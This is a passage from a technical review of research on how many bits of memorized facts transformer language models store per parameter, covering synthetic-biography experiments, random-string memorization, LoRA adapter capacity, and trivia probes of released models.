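An experiment on editing facts shows the same separation. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sentences about books and their authors, around a frozen MLP that already held the facts. They then changed 10% of the facts and replaced the MLP with a new one built for the revised list, without retraining anything else. The edited model scored 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards changing the chosen facts, leaving the others alone and handling rephrased questions. The best existing editing method scored 0.550. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by about 2%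 on the other words in the text, so the rest of the network worked about as well with the new MLP. This was a favourable case, however, because the designers had confined the facts to one module from the start.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP of this kind, trained or constructed, can be rewritten exactly as a Hebbian memory of examples, provided the examples are varied enough. The proof is an algebraic identity that starts from the MLP's own outputs, so it would hold equally for an MLP that adds numbers. It therefore doesn't show that training stores facts in the weights as sums of outer products. The constructions have also only been tried in transformers with one layer, and it would take experiments on pretrained language models to find out whether their MLPs work in a similar way.

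### A challenge to write the weights by hand

Two interpretability researchers have set a public challenge based on the gap between constructed and trained networks. The network must memorize three-token sequences, producing the third token when given the first two. The organizers assign the third token at random so that there is no pattern to learn. Contestants have to calculate the weights without gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimizer. Formulas, step-by-step procedures and simple regressions are allowed, because the organizers want a method that explains how the network stores its facts.

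The organizers first trained a one-layer transformer with every combination of its parts switched on or off. Adding the MLP raised the number of sequences it could learn by 60% to 373%, more than any other change. Learned attention did no better than adding the two tokens' vectors together, and often did worse, probably because it is harder to train. So the challenge uses a simplified network in which the two tokens feed directly into one layer of neurons, which feeds into the output.

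The organizers' own entry assigns each answer a set of neurons that overlaps with the sets for other answers. It chooses input weights of 1, 0 or −1 so that all of an answer's neurons are inactive whenever that answer is correct. Each active neuron in an answer's set lowers that answer's score, so the correct answer scores exactly zero, and a wrong answer usually scores less because at least one of its neurons is probably active. If only 90% of the sequences have to be right, this network's capacity grows with size almost as fast as a trained network's, but it holds about 9.7 times fewer sequences. It holds about 3.5 times fewer if the output weights are trained and only the input weights are set by hand. If every sequence has to be right, the fully handmade version does much worse, and it falls further behind as the networks get larger.

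A far more efficient solution exists if the layer has one more neuron than there are possible input tokens. The first token switches off every neuron except its own and one that is always on. The second token then sets the activity of the first token's neuron to the number of the answer, *a*. The network can score each answer number *x* as 2*ax* − *x*², which is highest when *x* equals *a*. This stores the answer for every possible pair of tokens without errors, and the input weights hold the answers as a plain table. One participant extended the idea to smaller layers by giving up on tokens that have no neuron of their own. The organizers doubt that training would ever find such a solution, because only two neurons are active for each sequence.

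They have the same doubt about the December 2025 construction. It beat their own entry in preliminary tests but still fell well short of a trained network, and they preferred to look for methods that gradient descent might plausibly learn.

Gradient descent can leave even a small network with fewer facts than it could hold. One combination of components in the organizers' transformer learned at most 504 sequences in training. When a participant copied in the weights of a similar network that had learned 672, the combination got all 672 right.

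One of the organizers has since reported that AI agents working on the challenge found hand-written solutions that perform about as well as trained networks, and sometimes slightly better. He had not yet verified or published them. If they are correct, they will largely close the gap in capacity, but hand-written networks can still store facts differently from trained ones. The organizers' entry marks the correct answer with inactive neurons, while the trained networks seem to mark it with active ones. The trained weights are also spread over a range, while the entry's weights take only a few fixed values.

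The organizers want to be able to add, remove and find facts in a model, and one organizer cares most about finding them. If memorized sequences take up much of a language model's weights, knowing what such storage usually looks like would make those weights less confusing to study. The agents are now searching for solutions whose weights and neuron activity also resemble those of a trained network.

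## Models trained on invented biographies

A hand-built network shows what some setting of the weights can hold, but language models get their weights from training. To measure how much information training stores in the weights, researchers need a training text whose information they can count exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li made one from biographies of invented people, and their experiments produced the figure of about 2 bits per parameter.

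### The biographies and the models

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people to study when a model can answer questions about facts in its training text. For their 2024 capacity experiments, they generated between 10,000 and 20 million people. Each biography has six sentences, each giving one of the person's attributes. Every time, a program picks each sentence from about 50 templates and shuffles the order of the six. That allows some 11 trillion versions of each biography, so a model is almost never trained on the same version twice, though the facts stay the same.

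In the main runs, each person had 1,000 exposures, meaning 1,000 differently worded biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li count exposures instead of passes over the text because a fact can recur within one pass. They think it plausible that a single pass through Wikipedia would show a model the capital of the United States 1,000 times.

The models were versions of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, with a few modern changes. They had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. Some were shallow and wide, others deep and narrow. They were trained from random weights, only on the biographies.

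### The capacity ratio

The lower bound on a network's size given its loss also works in the other direction: from a trained model's loss, an experimenter can calculate how many bits it must have stored. Allen-Zhu and Li add up the loss only on the tokens that carry information, such as the date in "was born on October 2, 1996". Dividing the stored bits by the number of parameters P gives the capacity ratio:

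R = N × (27.3 − loss on names + 47.6 − loss on values) / P

N is the number of people. Picking one name from the pool of 160 million takes 27.3 bits, and one person's attributes contain 47.6 bits. Both losses are in bits per person. A model that has learned everything has a loss of zero on values and log₂ N on names.

One of the largest runs used invented biographies of ten million people and a 20-layer model with about 255 million parameters. The dataset contains 516 million bits, so a model of that size with perfect recall would store 2.02 bits per parameter. Training it for 1,000 exposures took 8.5 days on 64 GPUs.

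The ratio measures capacity only when the model has stored nearly as much as it can. If the same model had trained on 10,000 people, it would have learned them all, but its ratio would have been close to zero. So Allen-Zhu and Li varied both the number of people and the model size, and looked for the highest ratio.

After 1,000 exposures, the peak ratio of stored bits to parameters was at least 2 at every scale tested, and no model exceeded 2.3. Models that needed to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned their datasets almost perfectly, so storing B bits of such facts would take about B/1.8 parameters. Depth and width made little difference, except that one-layer models did slightly worse.

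The evidence for the upper limit is thinner for large models. For datasets of two million people or more, Allen-Zhu and Li trained only one model size per dataset at 1,000 exposures, and they chose that size so that perfect recall would give a ratio of about 2. Those runs show that large models can reach 2, but not whether they could reach 3.

### Other facts, other wordings and questions

The ratio also stayed at 2 or above when the researchers replaced the biographies with random ID numbers. They varied the number of attributes per person from 1 to 50, the number of possible strings per attribute from 10 to 10,000 and the length of each string from 1 to 50 tokens.

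A more realistic test used biographies written by Llama 2, a model from Meta. It wrote 40 for each person, which for a million people came to 22 gigabytes. The peak ratio was still about 2, so training on 40 biographies of each person didn't require a model 40 times as large. The ratio was slightly lower than before, probably because Llama 2 added irrelevant details that took up space.

A low loss on the biographies doesn't prove that a model can use the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore trained each model further on questions such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?", with answers, for half of the people. They then asked about the other half. The models had read those people's biographies but had never seen questions about them. They answered these questions nearly as accurately as they completed sentences from the biographies. Only the models right at the limit of their capacity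 did noticeably worse, by a factor of about 1.2.

A model's ability to answer questions depends on varied wording in the training data. In another version of the data, each person had one fixed biography that the model read 1,000 times. The capacity ratio was only slightly lower, but Allen-Zhu and Li had found in earlier work that models trained on such data could answer almost no questions. Such a model contains about as many bits as one trained on varied text, but it can produce them only by reciting the biographies.

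### Training time, architecture and precision

With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, the peak ratio fell to about 1, and differences between architectures appeared. When fully trained, the Llama and Mistral designs matched GPT-2, as did a GPT-2 with no MLP layers. After 100 exposures, the Llama and Mistral designs stored about 1.3 times less than GPT-2. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the shortfall to gated MLPs, which multiply two transformed copies of the input together and are harder to train. With this shorter training, removing GPT-2's MLP layers reduced storage by a factor of more than 1.5, but shrinking them to a quarter of their size had almost no effect.

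They also tested mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs and sends each token to only one or two of them. A model with 32 experts per layer uses about 9% of its parameters on any one token. Counting all its parameters, it stored only 1.3 times fewer bits per parameter than GPT-2 after 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times fewer after 100. Nearly all the parameters stored facts, including those idle for most tokens.

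Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 caused no loss of memorized facts, even in models that had memorized as much as they could. Rounding to 4 bits cut the amount stored to 0.7 bits per parameter, about a sixth of the 4-bit maximum. The researchers used a standard tool that rounds parameters after training, and they suggest that a model trained with the rounding in place might keep more.

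The figure of 2 bits per parameter is an average, so it doesn't imply that two bits of a birthday can be read from one weight. Allen-Zhu and Li report that removing the last layer of a nearly full model could make it lose much more than that layer's share of the facts. They compare the storage to a safe with several combination locks. Their paper omits the details of this experiment, so the result is only weak evidence about where the facts are stored.

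The biographies have since become a standard test. Allen-Zhu (2025) reused the 100-exposure version in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* to compare new architectures. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) uses 15,000 invented people to test whether a fact takes up space twice when it appears both in a biography and as a question with its answer.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, used the test on networks that run the same layers several times before producing a token. Repeating layers adds no parameters, so the counting argument gives no reason to expect more storage. The models had 1 to 40 million parameters and were trained on biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, with each person appearing 1,000 times. They stored about 2 bits per parameter, whether they used four loops or none.

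Looping, or running the same layers several times, did not let a network store more facts, but it did help with computation. On arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, a two-layer network got 78% right when run six times and 7.5% when run once. A network with twelve separate layers, and so about six times the parameters, got 35%.

### Useful facts among junk

Most web text contains few facts worth learning. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by mixing the biographies they wanted the model to learn with "junk", which made up seven-eighths of the training tokens. The junk was biographies of 100 million other invented people, each appearing too rarely for a model to learn anything about them. The approximate ratios below count only the useful facts and are based on the losses the researchers report relative to a clean run with 100 exposures.

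| Junk | Exposures of each useful fact | Loss against the clean run | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | none | 1 |
| 100 million people | 100 | 20-fold | 0.05 |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3-fold | 0.3 |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5-fold | 0.7 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3-fold | 0.8 |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | none | 1 |
| 100 million people, useful text tagged | 100 | 2-fold | 0.5 |
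| 100 million people, useful text tagged | 300 | none | 1 |

The junk mostly slowed learning, since further exposures recovered much of the loss. But even after 1,000 exposures, the ratio was less than half the ratio of 2 reached with clean text. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm.

The tag was one special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org". The researchers did not tell the models what the token meant, so the models had to learn from the text that what followed it was worth storing. The junk in this experiment had exactly the same form as the useful text, whereas ordinary web junk often looks unlike an encyclopedia. Models may therefore already be able to tell the two apart to some extent, and the loss in practice may be smaller than 20-fold.

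### Why facts take so many exposures

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) partly explains why a model would need as many as a thousand exposures to learn one birthday. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on similar biographies. They held out some sentence templates for each person and measured recall only on those, so a model could not succeed by remembering wording.

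The models learned in three stages. They first learned which values were common for each attribute, which is enough to name a plausible university but not the right one. The loss then stayed flat at the level of a model that has no information about individuals. Finally, the loss fell as the models learned each person's attributes. The length of the flat stage was almost proportional to the number of people.

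During the flat stage, the model was learning how to look things up. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by saving one model's attention patterns at different points in training, then training a second model from scratch that had to use the saved patterns. With patterns from after the flat stage, the second model had no flat stage. They suggest that when the model predicts the wrong university, the error signal arises at the university's position in the text, and attention has to link that position to the person's name before the error can change what the model stores about the name.

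When some people appeared much more often than others, the flat stage was shorter and the models learned sooner how to look facts up, but they then took longer to learn the rare people. Training on a small group first and on everybody afterwards gave the best results. This suggests that some of the 1,000 exposures in Allen-Zhu and Li's runs went into learning how to recall any fact. A large model that can already do this might need fewer exposures to learn a new fact, and Zucchet and colleagues did find that new people became easier to learn as training went on.

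Training a finished model on biographies of new people also made its recall of the original people collapse within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a small MLP with no attention behaved the same way, so new associations probably overwrite old ones in the MLP layers. Mixing in biographies of the original people only partly prevented the loss.

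When the models began to learn about the people in the training data, they also began to give confident, wrong answers about people who were not in it.

### Real companies and Wikidata

Real facts, unlike invented ones, often follow patterns. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used a table of 10 million real companies with 22 fields, including the founding date, the legal representative and the longitude. They trained models with 20 million to 500 million parameters to complete one fixed sentence per fact. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on while still reproducing more than 95% of them exactly.

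Capacity grew linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters, not counting those in the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors), correctly predicted the capacity of a model with 308 million. Training time mattered as much as it had for the invented people. With fewer than about 35 passes over the facts, the models could memorize almost nothing accurately, and capacity levelled off at about 1,000 passes.

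Their models gained little from facts that follow from other facts. A model could learn to give a company's registration number from its name, or its name from the number. Learning both directions for the same companies was as hard as learning one direction for some companies and the other for different ones. By the counting argument, the second direction needs almost no extra bits, since a list of pairs can be read either way. The models also gained little when learning the difference between two companies' longitudes, which can be calculated from the longitudes themselves. Learning one attribute of a company made another easier to learn only when the two were closely matched, such as the company's type and the code for that type. So the trained models used more space than the shortest description of their facts requires.

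Models could correctly guess some real facts they had not memorized. A model could sometimes give the longitude of a company it had never seen, because the name included a region. It could also guess that a fruit shop has less registered capital than an investment company.

The models memorized fewer facts of one kind when they also learned other facts or skills. When one attribute appeared more often than another, the models memorized more of the frequent one and less of the rare one. Teaching facts in sequence was worse. One model recalled 76% of the book authors it had learned, but none of them after it was trained on longitudes. Training on unrelated language tasks, such as judging whether product reviews were positive, also lowered the share of facts the model memorized.

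Lu and colleagues use a similar straight line to estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorize all of Wikidata, a public database that they put at about 15 billion facts, in 100 passes. That is 67 parameters per fact. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures, so at that rate each Wikidata fact would have to contain 67 bits, compared with an average of 8 for an attribute in the biographies. Wikidata facts may well contain more than 8 bits, because their subjects and values are more varied. But the straight line may also be too low, which would make the 1,000 billion an overestimate. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that Lu and colleagues tried too few training settings and used too little computing power for their models to reach full capacity on larger datasets. It makes the same criticism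 of Morris and colleagues, who measured about 3.6 bits per parameter on random strings.

### From invented people to Wikipedia

Allen-Zhu and Li draw a much more optimistic conclusion from their figure of 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks combined.

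The estimate starts from the number of words in English Wikipedia, which was about 4.5 billion in early 2024. Based on publishers' catalogues, the researchers judge that 100,000 textbooks of 160,000 words each would cover everything in all other textbooks, which adds 16 billion words. They believe these 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, but they give no calculation for this. That would be less than 0.7 bits per word.

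The paper's data gives a higher figure. Its example biography has 54 words and would contain about 52 bits in the dataset of ten million people, or nearly one bit per word. At that density, Wikipedia and the textbooks would contain about 20 billion bits, and storing them would take a model with about 10 billion parameters. The real density could be lower, because textbooks repeat each other a lot, or higher, because much of what they teach doesn't fit into triples of subject, attribute and value. The conclusion reverses within this range of densities, so it is uncertain.

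The claim also assumes full training on clean text. With 100 exposures per fact, the same model would store 7 billion bits, half of what the claim needs. Showing a model the 20.5 billion words 1,000 times would take more text than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Well-known facts appear thousands of times on the web, but obscure ones, such as the date a minor novelist died, do not. A general-purpose model also has to learn grammar, reasoning and programming, and Lu and colleagues found that learning other skills leaves less capacity for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li never trained a model with more than about 0.5 billion parameters, so the claim extends their result to a model 14 times as large.

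Even if the claim about Wikipedia were right, it would not extend to all public facts. Storing Wikidata alone would take about 60 billion parameters, at 8 bits per fact and 2 bits per parameter.

Invented facts drawn uniformly at random are good for measuring capacity because a model can't guess them and can't have seen them in earlier training. They also allow a fair comparison of architectures, since every model is given the same number of bits to memorize. They can't be used to measure how many bits a real fact takes, because that depends on how well the model could have guessed the fact from everything else it has learned.

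These experiments also reveal little about how a model divides its space between common and rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model stores 1 bit per parameter of knowledge it meets only 100 times, but every fact in those runs was equally rare. In real training text, rare facts compete for space with facts that appear thousands of times, and in Lu and colleagues' experiments models preferentially memorized the more common facts.

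## Models trained on random strings, and why the figures differ

A biography is mostly ordinary English, so Allen-Zhu and Li had to separate the facts from the wording before they could count bits. Morris and colleagues instead trained models on strings of random tokens. These strings have no patterns, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorizing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, nearly twice the figure for biographies. Other groups have since reported figures from 0.8 to 4, partly because they count different things and train their models differently.

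### Memorization measured by compression

A technique called arithmetic coding turns a language model's predictions into a compressed file of about log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the model gives the whole string. A short file can mean that the model knows English well or that it saw this very string in training. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues compare the model with a reference model that has learned the same kind of text from other data or from much more of it. The number of bits of a string *x* that the model has memorized is

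M(*x*) = log₂(1/*p*_ref(*x*)) − log₂(1/*p*(*x*)),

or zero if the result is negative. This is the saving from the trained model minus the saving from the reference model, because the string's uncompressed length cancels out. Suppose a sentence takes 100 bits with the reference model and 30 with the trained one. The trained model has then memorized 70 bits of it. If the sentence takes 30 bits with either model, the count is zero, even if the trained model can recite it.

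Random strings remove the need for a reference model, because no model can encode new ones in fewer bits, on average, than they contain. Each string is 64 tokens long, and each token is chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token contains 11 bits and a string contains 704. If a model encodes a training string in fewer than 704 bits, it has memorized the difference. For example, if training raises the probability of every correct token to one half, the string takes 64 bits to encode and the model has stored the other 640.

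Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models from scratch on datasets of increasing size, for a million steps each. The models stored nearly all of the small datasets, but beyond a certain size the total stored levelled off, and that level is the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit, so doubling the precision raised it by only 9%. Individual models ranged from about 2.9 to 4.2. The 2026 conference version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives an overall estimate of about 3.6.

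### What happens with real text

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on 64-token pieces of web pages, after removing duplicates. Their reference was a model of the same size trained on the whole collection. The amount memorized rose with the size of the dataset until the model was full, and then fell. Loss on new text fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent. The second fall began roughly when the data outgrew the model's capacity.

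Their explanation is that a model without room to store every piece of text separately has to store what the pieces have in common. When trained on the largest datasets, the models could complete their training text about as often as comparable text they had never seen, so they could complete a piece without memorizing it. The pieces they memorized most had the rarest words, and included stray passages in other languages. This agrees with Feldman's argument that learners have to memorize unusual examples.

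Measured memorization can fall while the facts stay in the weights. A reference model trained on a large sample of the web has also learned that Paris is the capital of France, so the formula subtracts those bits and counts them as generalization. Allen-Zhu and Li would count them as stored knowledge. The compression measure is suited to testing what a model reveals about its particular training set, but with a strong reference model it leaves out most of the facts that people ask language models about.

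Models with spare capacity can also generalize. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. They trained the models on half of all possible problems and tested them on the other half. Many models with estimated capacities well above what they needed to memorize the training problems learned the rule without any delay. If capacity alone decided the outcome, these models would have memorized the problems first.

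Only larger models fitted the training problems first and solved new ones later, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye attribute this delay to larger models memorizing faster. They timed how long models of each size took to memorize random answers and to learn division, and found the size at which memorizing became faster. Across ten primes, this size ranked the primes almost perfectly by the model size at which grokking began, although it was typically 48% too high. Division has a very short rule, and Song and Ye used strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which probably favours short rules. Web text may well behave differently, but their result shows that models can generalize even when they have spare capacity.

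### Adapters on frozen models

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the random-string test to fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a trained model's weights and trains only pairs of thin matrices, adding the product of each pair to a selected weight matrix. For an *m* × *n* weight matrix, an adapter of rank *r* has *r*(*m* + *n*) parameters. People often share these small adapter files without the base model, and some contain information from private training data, so an adapter's capacity limits how much of that data it can expose.

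The main tests used a small model with 2.2 million parameters that the researchers had first trained on Wikipedia text. They measured storage after different numbers of training steps:

| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter, 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
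| Adapter on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |

The result for the whole model is close to the 3.83 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured at 32-bit precision. Adapters store less per parameter, and the amount depends on which layers they modify. At nearly the same size, an adapter on the MLP layers holds 51% more than one on the attention layers. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a released model with about half a billion parameters, the MLP adapter held more than four times as much per parameter as the attention adapter. An MLP adapter can change a position's prediction directly, whereas an attention adapter has to change it through information gathered from earlier positions.

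The figure also depends on the frozen model, sometimes only because of the scale of its output scores. The rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter when Tan and colleagues attached it to a model with random weights. That model's output scores were so small that it could not give any token a probability above about 2%, so the adapter could store at most about half of each token's 11 bits. When they added one trainable number that multiplied all the output scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than it did on the pretrained model.

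Rank-1 adapters on the released models Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.22 and 2.00 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps. These figures are lower bounds. Training the smaller model's adapter for 64,000 steps raised its figure to 2.53, which was still rising by 6 to 8% with each doubling of training time. A pretrained model also starts at a disadvantage because it was trained on language. Qwen2.5-0.5B initially needs an average of 1,068 bits to encode a 704-bit random string, and the measure counts nothing for a string until the adapter brings its encoding below 704 bits. With 6,400 strings, the figure after 16,000 steps was zero, although the adapter had surely learned something about them.

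### Random labels and random facts

To get a capacity figure for their own transformers, Song and Ye trained very small ones, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, on random examples. Each example had four random tokens as input and one random token as the answer, drawn from 115 possibilities, so each answer held 6.8 bits of information. The most that each model stored rose linearly with its size, by 0.785 bits per extra parameter, or 0.83 if the fitted line is forced through zero.

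Their training settings were poorly suited to memorizing. Besides the strong weight decay, they used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, and they stopped a run after 100 passes without progress or 5,000 passes in all. These choices were appropriate for their purpose of comparing memorizing with learning division under similar conditions. But 0.785 is what these settings achieved, and Song and Ye are clear that it is not an upper limit for the architecture.

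By contrast, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* tuned the training extensively. The researchers generated random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an answer, and gave every subject and relation its own token. For 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, they looked for the narrowest one-layer GPT-2 that could recall every fact. Each search ran 60 trials of training settings under each of two learning-rate schedules, and the model saw each fact up to 40,000 times. For the six datasets with at least 1,560 facts, the smallest successful models held 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

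The paper's main claim, that the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, sounds much more dramatic, but most of the facts must be in the embedding table, which has a row for every subject and therefore grows with the dataset. The largest dataset contains about 700,000 bits, and the attention and MLP layers of the model that learned it had only 4,617 parameters. Storing the dataset in those layers would take 152 bits per parameter, more than a 32-bit number can hold. The embedding table has the other 99% of the parameters.

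The researchers also shrank the table by using fewer subjects and more relations, while keeping the number of facts at 9,216. With 144 subjects and 64 relations, the table had about a quarter of the model's parameters, and the model had to be much wider. The paper's figures for that model imply about 1.8 bits per parameter, so the rate stays close to 2 even when most of the parameters are outside the table.

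Heavy tuning also changed the result for facts that can be inferred from one another. Lu and colleagues had found that models save almost no space on such facts, and the researchers found no saving either when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size. With the full search, relations that run both ways, such as being someone's sibling, could be stored in narrower models than unrelated facts in every dataset of 360 facts or more.

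### Comparing the estimates

| Study | Data | What counts as stored | Precision | Training length | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | Bits saved, including on partly learned strings | 16-bit; 32-bit | 1 million steps | 3.51; 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random strings | Same | 32-bit | 256,000 steps | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters on the small model | Random strings | Same, per trainable parameter | 32-bit | 256,000 steps | 2.0–3.4 |
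| Tan and colleagues, rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 | Random strings | Same, per trainable parameter | 32-bit adapter on a 16-bit model | 16,000–64,000 steps | 2.0–2.5, still rising |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Bits saved on names and attributes | 16-bit, with no loss at 8-bit | 1,000 exposures | 2.0–2.3 |
| *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* | Random facts | Only datasets recalled in full | 16-bit | Up to 40,000 exposures | 2.0–2.2 |
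| Song and Ye | Random labels | Bits saved on the label, minus bits lost on bad predictions | 32-bit | Up to 5,000 passes | 0.8 |

The figures differ partly because researchers define capacity differently, and the most important choice is whether to count half-learned strings. Tan and colleagues' adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 98% of the bits in 800 strings, 93% in 1,600 and 54% in 3,200, which is 1.0, 1.9 and 2.2 bits per parameter. With the same adapter and training, an experimenter who required 95% of the bits to be stored would report a capacity between 1.0 and 1.9, and one who counted any saving, however small, would report 2.2.

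The choice of which parameters to count can change the figure even more. For the largest set of random facts, it changes the figure from 152 bits per parameter to 2.2. Adapter figures count only the parameters that training changed, although the adapter can't produce a string without the frozen model around it. Precision has a much smaller effect, at least between 16 and 32 bits.

Training length affected the results in every study that varied it. Increasing exposures from 100 to 1,000 doubled the storage of biographies, and the whole-model figure in Tan and colleagues' experiments rose by 30% between 16,000 and 256,000 training steps.

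But training length doesn't explain why models store random strings more densely than facts. The random-fact models had up to 40 times as many exposures as Allen-Zhu and Li's and still stored about 2 bits per parameter. Tan and colleagues' whole model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps. Its datasets contained at least 8 bits per parameter, so each string had at most about 330 exposures by then.

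Partial recall may explain some of the gap. A model trained on far more random data than it can hold can store whichever bits are easiest, while a model that has to recall every fact must store the harder ones too. This can't be the whole explanation, because Allen-Zhu and Li's calculation also counts partial recall, and they trained some of their models on more data than the models could hold. Facts may take more capacity to store because the model has to retrieve a value from a name instead of continuing a string. A direct test would be to train one architecture on both kinds of data with the same settings, which none of the studies in the table did.

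It is also unclear why the random-label figure is so low. The random-fact models also stored one answer per input, and some were about the same size as Song and Ye's, yet they held more than twice as much per parameter. The training settings are the most likely cause, but the inputs also differed, and nobody has varied the two separately.

For recalling facts, 2 bits per parameter is better supported than 3.6, because two groups using very different methods arrived at it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a theoretical range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to estimate the size of released models from the facts they can recall.

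### Capacity is a ceiling

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues estimate that such a model's training text takes up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Averaged over the text's 15 trillion tokens, the capacity is about 0.002 bits per token, or 2 bits for a document of 1,000 tokens. Actual storage is very uneven, since a model can store a much-repeated passage in full and nothing specific to most other documents.

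A deployed model probably stores less than 3.6 gigabytes of memorized information. Morris and colleagues reached 3.6 bits per parameter by training models only to memorize, for a million steps. A deployed model uses some of its capacity for other skills, and it is trained on most of its text only a few times.

Memorization also slows as a model fills up. In Song and Ye's experiments, the time a model took to memorize random labels grew exponentially with the fraction of its estimated capacity that the labels would fill. Their fitted curve gives about 15 passes over the data for labels that fill 2% of capacity and about 3,100 passes for labels that fill half. They tested only up to about half of capacity, using very small models and settings that slowed memorization, so the exact numbers won't carry over to large language models. But if the curve has a similar shape there, a model that sees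 a rare fact a few dozen times would store it only if it had plenty of spare capacity.

Each figure in the table is the most that some group got a model to store by gradient descent. A model might store more with better training or with weights set by hand. The only proven limit is the precision of the parameters, 16 or 32 bits each.

Ordinary fine-tuning can use a tiny part of an adapter's storage capacity. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems. They measured how much better it compressed the answers to those problems than the answers to comparable new ones, then subtracted the result for adapters trained on different problems. This left about 193 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could have stored 4.4 million bits.

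Private information can be at risk even when use is low. The researchers also planted random secrets, such as a two-digit code for an invented user, among training questions that the adapter could otherwise answer from the prompt. The adapter stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits in the eight-digit ones. It stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit number that appeared once in the training set, and 23.8 bits when the number appeared 16 times. The same adapter stored none of the secrets when trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. The model almost never guessed a secret correctly, so it received almost no reward for doing so.

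## Released models questioned on obscure facts

Allen-Zhu and Li could count the bits in their biographies because they had invented the people in them. Nobody can do this for a commercial model, whose developer usually keeps the training text private, so researchers question the finished model instead. In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues gave language models sentences with a missing word, such as the name of a writer's birthplace, and found that the models could fill in many facts with no reference text to consult. A year later Adam Roberts and colleagues trained models to answer trivia questions from memory, and the larger models got more right. Such studies usually take a right answer as a sign that the model has stored the fact and a wrong answer as a sign that it hasn't, but later work has found many exceptions to both.

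### Guessing a model's size from trivia

In April 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI (not the Li who worked with Allen-Zhu), published Incompressible Knowledge Probes, a set of 1,400 factual questions. He wanted to estimate how many parameters closed models have, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose this. By the counting argument, a model that knows more obscure facts is probably larger.

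The questions come in seven tiers of 200. Li took 557 of them from Wikidata, and another 345 ask for the research field of a particular computer scientist. A language model wrote 401 more, but most of these turned out to be easy, because a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know. Six "landmark" models of increasing size determine a question's tier:

| Tier | Smallest landmark model that answers correctly | Parameters | Example |
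|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | Capital of Norway (Oslo) |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* (Elgar) |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | Founding year of Hunan Normal University (1938) |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park (1980) |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | about 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine (1810) |
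| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia (2006) |
| 7 | none | | River that the Bolshaya Khopa flows into (Soyana) |

Some placements look odd. For example, the date of the Battle of Hastings is in tier 3, which should mean that a model with 7.6 billion parameters got it wrong.

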